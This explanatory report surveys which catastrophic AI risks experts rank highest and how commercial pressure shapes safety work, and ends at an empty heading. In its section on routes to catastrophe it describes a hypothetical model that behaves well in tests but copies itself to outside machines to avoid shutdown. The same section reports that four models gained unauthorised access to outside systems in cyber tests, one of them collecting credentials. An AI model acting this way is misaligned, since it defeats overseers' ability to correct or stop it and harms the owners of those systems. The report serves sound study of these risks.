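# Which catastrophic AI risks safety researchers fear most, and how commercial pressure affects their work

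## Who AI safety researchers are, which catastrophes they study and what commercial pressure means

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Their subjects range from chatbots that produce hate speech to the possibility that machines more capable than people escape human control. They disagree about which possible catastrophe deserves the most attention. Many of them work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies gain by releasing new models quickly, and many researchers elsewhere depend on them for access, jobs or money. This makes it harder to know how far researchers' stated priorities and choice of work are their own.

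### Where safety researchers work

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

Safety staff inside frontier labs train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and study their inner workings. Academics do related research in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted. External evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test companies' models for dangerous abilities, with whatever access the companies grant. Governments also employ researchers. The UK's AI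 Security Institute, with 50 people, is the largest entry in McAleese's technical table.

By the same table, only about 90 people did technical safety work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. This figure is probably too low. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers questioned the figures for the labs, and McAleese agreed they could be underestimates, partly because many employees spend only some of their time on safety work.

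*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts AI safety research into three broad kinds. The first involves no experiments and includes lists of possible harms, arguments about how future systems might behave, and proposals for regulation. In the second, researchers try to understand existing models by measuring what they can do, attacking them as an ill-intentioned user would (red-teaming), or tracing the computations inside them (interpretability). In the third, researchers try to make models less harmful, for instance by filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, or finding ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

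Much of this work addresses several dangers at once. According to a reply posted under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the largest group of technical staff does experimental work on topics such as alignment and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which is relevant to both accidents and deliberate abuse. A researcher's job title therefore doesn't reliably show which dangers that researcher fears.

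### Four routes to catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as a million deaths or more, though the threshold varies between studies. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as existential even if it killed few people.

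Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use AI. Suppose that a small group wants to release a dangerous virus but lacks the expertise. A model could answer the group's questions and correct its mistakes, providing the help of a specialist the group could never have recruited. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Cyberattacks are the other standard example of misuse.

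Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. Researchers fear that it would lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. For example, a company might let thousands of copies of a model run its computer systems. If training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, it might have learned that being switched off would prevent this. It could then behave well in tests but copy itself to outside machines when it got the chance, and staff might not notice until they could no longer shut it down.

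Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise a three-step argument from earlier work for expecting something like this. First, more capable systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Second, training may give them the wrong goals, as it already has in small experiments where a system pursued a badly specified reward or carried the wrong goal into a new setting. Third, since resources help with almost any goal, a system with the wrong one would have reason to gather them at people's expense. Sceptics can object to each step, most obviously by doubting that lessons from small experiments apply to very capable systems.

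*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One collected login credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. By Anthropic's account, the models broke through limits while trying to complete their tasks, which is worrying but less so than if they had been pursuing plans of their own.

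In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, and the AI may do exactly what it is told. Today, a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some will refuse. If obedient AI systems did those people's work, nobody would be left to refuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and noted another about authoritarian governments building surveillance states.

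Automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. It is best understood as something that speeds up the other dangers. If a lab's safety team needs three months to examine a new model, but automated researchers start producing a better one every six weeks, the team will soon be testing outdated models. Dangerous abilities then reach the public before defences do, a misaligned model may help to train the next one, and the leading company or country pulls further ahead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

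Some of this is already happening. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research" (quoted by Nolan). If those models misbehave, they could undermine the work meant to catch misbehaviour.

Readers have disagreed about the risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the list is good evidence that Anthropic considers these harms possible, but it doesn't reliably show which ones Anthropic thinks are most likely.

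### Whether "AI safety" means only catastrophe

Those four dangers dominate the debate about frontier AI, but many researchers study smaller harms that already occur, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. People disagree about whether this work counts as "AI safety".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, argue that they are. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think most safety researchers would agree if asked, but that these researchers often act as if the field covered only catastrophes caused by future systems. As evidence, they cite mission statements, introductory texts and a 2024 study of the field that described its members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events".

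They argue that large and small harms have common causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Methods for making models robust or for seeing inside them work much the same way whatever the size of the harm. They also have a practical concern that counting only catastrophes automatically puts useful work on present harms at a disadvantage, along with experts who might have contributed to work on catastrophes as well. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation of what they sell now.

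One worry is that a broader field would neglect the worst outcomes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first wherever it prevented more harm per unit of effort, though they suspect that it often would not prevent more. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people can compare work on catastrophes fairly with work on present harms. They also point out that research on existing systems is much easier to assess. Choosing work by its demonstrated results would therefore favour present harms even if future ones mattered more.

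Researchers also disagree about whether safety covers deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm, which leaves most deliberate misuse to the neighbouring field of security. These differences in definition can affect survey results. A survey of "AI safety researchers" that recruits people who joined the field because they feared extinction will find a lot of concern about it, and one that leaves out security specialists may find less concern about misuse.

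### Three questions behind a ranking

People who agree on the list of dangers can still rank them differently, depending on whether they ask how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or where extra effort would help most. The last question matters most to somebody choosing a career or giving away money. The table uses invented figures for the next ten years.

| Harm | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Cut in the chance from an extra $100 million | Expected deaths averted |
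|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power grids | 10% | 1 million | 5 percentage points | 50,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 5% | 50 million | 2 percentage points | 1 million |
| Loss of control that ends in extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 |

The cyberattack is the most likely catastrophe, and loss of control is the worst. Loss of control also has by far the highest expected harm, which is chance multiplied by deaths, at 80 million deaths. But the money does the most good against the pandemic because, in this example, nobody knows how to do much about loss of control.

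The last column is also the least certain. If the money cut the chance of loss of control by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.01, it would avert 1.6 million expected deaths, and loss of control would rank first. No experiment could detect so small a difference. The ranking depends on values too, because anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will put the loss in the third row far above eight billion lives.

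A researcher who studies biological weapons may well think loss of control is the greater danger. Survey respondents' probability estimates alone will not show what they think people should work on.

### How commercial pressure could act

Commercial pressure is the push to build and release AI sooner. It comes from rivals, investors, customers and staff pay tied to company value. Anthropic, for example, raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the close of trading that day (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Mills put its computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which require minimum payments even if it loses customers.

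Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a share structure that gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Outside investors therefore cannot vote through faster releases on their own, but they can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock less. The voting structure also does not protect Anthropic from competitors. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus,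 Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and will accept most limits on the pace of that research only if the whole industry does.

Pressure of this kind could affect safety work in at least four ways. The most direct is through the release date: a company that fears losing customers may allow less time for testing, or launch a model with problems it would otherwise have fixed. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and Mills connected this passage to the company's need to stay at the frontier. But in April 2026, while reportedly preparing to go public, Anthropic held back a model as too powerful to release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought that the decision could benefit the company. Caution can be good marketing,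 so a delay does not prove that commercial motives were absent.

The effect of commercial pressure on which topics researchers study is harder to observe. Customers dislike models that refuse harmless requests, so a lab has a business reason to fund better filters. It has less reason to fund a study that might conclude a product should never be released. In September 2026 Anthropic said that updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer interruptions could mean more accurate safeguards or looser ones, and the percentages alone do not show which. OpenAI was meanwhile warning customers that new safeguards might stop legitimate work, so labs sometimes add safeguards despite commercial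 pressure.

Written commitments are a third channel. Frontier labs publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A promise to stop is easy to make but can become very expensive to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped such a promise from its framework, as techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

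Finally, pressure may affect what staff feel able to say. Employees who own shares lose money if their warnings frighten investors, and those who criticise their employer may worry about their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that lab staff can speak publicly about catastrophe, in comments made "in a personal capacity". But signing it took less courage than contradicting an employer would, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. The statement also asked the US government to act without accusing any particular company of wrongdoing.

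## Surveys of AI experts in general

Anonymous surveys let people say what they fear without publicly contradicting their employer. Several teams have surveyed AI experts this way. In one study, experts gave 18 of 24 listed risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In another, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. These results can both be true because the teams asked different people different questions. Most respondents in both studies worked at universities or other research organisations, so these surveys are a better guide to opinion outside frontier labs than inside them.

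### Which risks a panel of specialists rated as most severe

A Delphi study surveys the same people several times. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and people can change their minds. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of a deadly cyberattack at 2% might raise it to 8% after reading a comment about hospitals losing power, but only if the engineer hadn't already considered hospitals. Repeating the questions should therefore clear up misunderstandings but leave real disagreements in place. Anonymity also makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, though they may still drift towards the group's average.

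*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. To join, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. According to the research team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from banks and other large companies. Only nine panel members said they worked for a frontier AI company.

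For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor would be predicting a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.5. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad but harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

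The experts did this twice. They first assumed "business as usual", where companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Then they assumed "pragmatic mitigations", where both make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
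|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The five risks are practically tied on severity. Their estimated chances of catastrophe are also less distinct than they look, because the confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization. The study is good evidence that specialists take all five risks seriously, but it leaves their order uncertain.

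Some of the labels are broader than they sound. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both this label and weapons. "Power centralization" includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so an economy in which a few companies became enormously rich might count even if nobody seized lasting control. Automated AI research appears only as one item in the list of dangerous capabilities, so the study can't show how experts would rank it against the other three routes to catastrophe.

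Misalignment had its own category. It missed the top five for average severity, but the experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is higher than their figure for false information. It still ranked lower because average severity also counts moderate harm. The experts expected false information to do considerable damage in most cases, but expected less harm from misalignment when it wasn't catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the severity ranking to a reader who cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

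The researchers also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most popular choice was only about twice as common as expected by chance.

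### Competition as a risk in its own right

Saeri and colleagues defined "competitive dynamics" as AI companies or states racing for advantage and becoming more likely to release unsafe systems as a result. The expert panel gave this a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In written comments, the experts also cited race pressure and the rewards for being first as reasons other severe risks might arise.

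This figure has two weaknesses as a measure of commercial pressure. First, it includes rivalry between countries, and a government racing for military advantage may care little about profit. Second, competition is more a cause of disasters than a separate kind of disaster. If a company rushed out a model and criminals used it to shut down a power grid, the event could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Competition did not make the top five in the question about personal concerns, perhaps because people preferred to name the harm they expected it to cause.

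Saeri and colleagues explain the problem with a familiar argument from economics. A company that delays a release to make it safer pays the full cost of the delay, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to do less for safety than the companies would collectively want. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that govern them, and thought that users and the public were the most exposed to harm. But they put the chance of catastrophe from governance failures at around 14%. Companies under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules, so the same pressure could cause both developers and governing bodies to fail.

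With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6% to 7%, a larger proportional drop than for any other risk in the table. But in that scenario, companies and governments have already agreed to make an effort, which competition might prevent. The 7% is an estimate of the danger left if they do act, and is little evidence of whether they will.

Misalignment fell 8 percentage points, to 9%. Power centralization fell 7 points, to 11%, a proportionally smaller drop. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. Inequality and unemployment (11%) and environmental harm (12%) also stayed above 10%.

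Saeri and colleagues do not conclude that misalignment is easier to reduce than power concentration. Experts may have thought that the risks whose estimates fell most were easier to deal with, or that work on them had already started. High estimates also have further to fall. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, and it did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

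### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means here

The researchers classed a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and human extinction as catastrophic. Treating the first two as equivalent works out at $100,000 per death. An expert who expected an expensive financial crash could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected the end of humanity. The study measures catastrophic risk under a fairly low threshold and cannot be used to estimate existential risk.

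In a trial of the questionnaire, the researchers set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI-related risks already involved more damage than that each year. Forecasts with even broader definitions produce much higher probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion.

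Readers also cannot combine the estimates for the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues never asked about the combined chance, and they warned against this kind of conclusion. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

Another problem is that experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. There were 125 people with expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralization, 68 in competition and 34 in environmental harm. People often specialise in a danger because they already think it is serious. If biosecurity experts give weapons 21% and economists give inequality 15%, the difference might come from the risks or from how the two groups think about probability. The question about top concerns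 avoids this problem because all the experts could choose from all 24 risks, but most of them were judging many subjects outside their field.

The scenarios were also vague. One expert might have taken "pragmatic mitigations" to mean companies testing their models a little more carefully, while another imagined strict laws with inspectors. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they worried that a specific budget or set of policies would influence people's answers. As a result, nobody can match the 8-point fall in misalignment risk to a particular policy.

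The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. A bank buys and uses AI, so it may prefer experts to hold developers responsible, as this panel did, but it has no obvious reason to want misalignment ranked below weapons. Recruitment seems a bigger concern. Some experts nominated themselves, others came through colleagues, and people who volunteer for a long study of AI risk are probably more worried than average.

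### What AI researchers say when nobody gives them a list

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London asked a much broader group a simpler question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020, and ran the survey in June and July 2024. About 7.6% of those invited started it, and about 4% gave usable responses, 4,260 in total.

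Most respondents were not safety specialists. They included people who build AI, scientists who use it in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. More than three-quarters worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents were also fairly optimistic about AI, and 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The open question was answered by 3,718 people. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in as many as three. Malicious use, meaning intentional harm, came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, at 9.9%. Safety researchers normally use "misuse" to mean intentional harm. Misinformation came next at 8.8%, then effects on jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control got 4.0%, power concentration 3.9% and existential risk 3.4%.

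The last figure drew the most attention because it suggests that public debate about extinction poorly reflects researchers' concerns. However, it depends on how the team defined its categories. An answer about rogue AI taking over counted as existential risk, while a fear of handing important decisions to a system with unknown aims counted as alignment and control. Adding advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to as much as 12%. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of those answers may not have concerned a catastrophe.

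Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts part of this point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even so, most respondents named something else. Merging categories would also increase the share for deliberate harm, since fraud and manipulation were counted separately. The survey suggests that loss of control concerned a minority of AI researchers in 2024 and that no single danger dominated.

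About 3.2% of respondents mentioned the development of AI for profit as a concern, and 2.1% criticised the control or behaviour of large technology companies. Together, these concerns may have been more common than existential risk. In a separate question, a majority agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Only 1.6% named the speed of development as their main worry. These researchers seem to have worried about commercial pressure mostly because it affects who controls AI and who benefits from it, and less because companies might skip safety tests.

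Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in industry and academia mentioned existential risk. If working for a company made people ignore that risk, we might expect the share in industry to be lower. People in firms were, however, more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. "Industry" here includes every kind of business that employs AI researchers, so these results are only weak evidence about safety teams at Anthropic or OpenAI. The survey also can't separate the effect of a job from differences in the kind of person who takes it.

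### How the wording changes the answer

An older series of surveys gives a very different impression. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people from October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

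The gap between 3% and 38% is smaller than it seems, because AI Impacts measured how many people thought the danger of extinction was substantial, while the London team measured how many named it as their main worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of destroying millions of jobs would count toward the 38%, but she may well name jobs as her main worry and so be left out of the 3%.

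O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts approach. They argue that asking for a probability treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the series focuses on existential risk. The results give the first objection some support. Some respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. Half of them gave the probability of this happening by each year in a list, and the other half gave a year for each probability in a list. The first group put the chance at 50% within 34 years, and the second within 17. A 10% chance of extinction is therefore not a precise estimate, since such a small change in the question can double the answer.

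The forecasts differed even more between tasks and jobs. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. A job consists of tasks, so these dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years, though they had asked about several particular jobs before asking about all jobs.

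The London question has problems too. It lets each person name only one worry, so any second concern goes unrecorded, and answers such as "it can be misused" could refer to cheating in an exam or to a biological weapon. Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular example. O'Donovan and colleagues also wrote that the AI safety field had put speculative long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones, and they called on policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Their question doesn't force this conclusion, but the 3% shouldn't be treated as any more neutral than the 38%.

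Grace and colleagues' other results fit the London survey quite well. In 2023, 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of all respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many AI researchers apparently expect AI to be good overall and worry most about ordinary harms, but still see a significant chance of disaster.

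The choice of respondents explains much of the remaining difference between the London survey and the Delphi study. Almost anyone who had written an AI paper could take part in the London survey, whereas the Delphi study recruited people who work on AI risk. The most comparable questions asked London respondents for their main worry and Delphi experts for their top three concerns. Deliberate harm came first in both, and false or manipulative information was near the top. Power concentration was chosen by 23.5% of the Delphi experts but mentioned by only 3.9% of the London respondents. A higher Delphi figure would be expected, because the experts had three choices and a list that included the option, but the size of the gap suggests that risk specialists also take the problem more seriously.

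Answers from 2023 or 2024 could also be poor evidence of what the same researchers think in December 2026, because forecasts can change quickly. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, but it moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Newer surveys of this type have been hard to find for some time. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked other forum users for one in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, having found only alternatives from 2022.

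The old results on automated AI research are still useful. Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that automating AI research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. So the idea had considerable support among ordinary AI researchers well before lab employees signed their joint statement about it in 2026. This result doesn't show how many respondents thought such an acceleration would be catastrophic.

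### Why experts disagree about loss of control

Surveys disagree partly because they ask different questions, but experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that explain this disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. About 9% of those who gave their occupation were AI safety researchers, at most about ten people.

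Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers tended to follow one of two patterns. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and the catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

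The safety researchers gave very different answers from everyone else on some questions. On whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, they averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 and 3.57. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Industry staff rejected this last statement more firmly than the safety researchers did. With so few of them in the sample, this might be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that people in industry see safety mainly as an obstacle.

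Experts on the Delphi panel differed in similar ways. One warned that there was "no unified theory" of how AI systems come to have goals, while another thought that any harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model". This may be one reason why misuse ranks high as a concern in surveys. A person who thinks of AI as a tool can still fear terrorists using it, or a company using it to dominate a market, but would have to change their mind about what AI is before fearing loss of control.

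Field suspects that many sceptics haven't come across the arguments. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that resources help with almost any goal, or knew only its name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

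There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to read about alignment. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They would probably know the vocabulary and share the concern, which could create a correlation even if learning the vocabulary changed nobody's mind.

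Field also ran a small experiment that could have supported the explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three, including an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, discussed dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small and uncertain to show that the reading had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result gives little reason to expect that explaining the arguments to experts would bring them to agree.

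### Support for slowing down

Experts who disagree about which catastrophe is most likely can still agree about what to do. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This result would be striking if the organisers had contacted authors as widely as the London team did, because most respondents to the London team's survey thought that AI's benefits at least matched its risks. It would be much less surprising if the respondents had volunteered because they were interested in catastrophe.

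"Slowing or stopping" also covers very different policies. The same majority might include a researcher who wants two extra months of testing before each release and one who wants a worldwide ban. Respondents may also have very different reasons, such as fear that automated research will make AI impossible to control, that a few companies will become too powerful, or that millions of people will lose their jobs.

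## Surveys and forecasts among safety specialists

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates of the danger from AI than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, a group of leading specialists gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A few months later, the median member of a broader panel of AI experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%. The difference between the questions explains part of the gap, but when forecasters from both groups spent weeks discussing the same question, their estimates hardly converged.

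### What safety leaders expected in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 Summit, and 59 agreed to have their answers made public. The organisers had Anthropic's model Claude write most of their account of the results, then checked its claims by hand.

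The median respondent put the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" at 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that wiped out humanity would count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. Two people who expected AI systems to run the world and treat humans kindly could have given very different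 answers.

This also means the 25% does not show which route to catastrophe respondents feared most. A dictator who used AI to rule forever might or might not count as disempowering humanity, since a human would still be in charge. One respondent did name a cause: "Competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence." This person couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable than themselves.

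### Where they wanted more effort

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, for example a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average (+0.78), and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures", work to make the long-term future good and not merely survivable, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less.

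Safety leaders may want more work on preventing AI-enabled dictatorship even if they fear misaligned AI more. If 400 people studied misalignment and 10 studied AI-enabled coups, someone who thought misalignment was three times as dangerous might still want the next new researcher to study coups, because the first few people in a field can often do the most useful work. One respondent said their answers were mainly about which problems "seem most neglected". Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian takeover because those agencies might cause it.

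Some respondents may also have understood the question differently. In the online discussion of the results, one critic guessed that some had imagined the whole field growing and voted for more of everything, while others had imagined a fixed budget, where more work on one danger means less on another. The average of −0.14 is close enough to zero that this difference in interpretation alone could explain it.

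Respondents' priorities also differed according to when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. Perhaps the second group thinks that researchers still have time to solve the problem, or that companies will solve it themselves because they need reliable products. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but this relationship was weak.

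Respondents then chose up to three fields, from a list of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate campaigns, and US-China relations.

Commercial incentives could be part of the reason. Frontier labs already fund technical research but have little reason to pay for campaigns against themselves, so people outside the labs have to fund those. The survey can't confirm this, and the published results compare people by when they expected AGI, not by employer. One respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". In memos for the event, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people more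 than money, and labs compete for the same people.

### Whether the guest list decided the result

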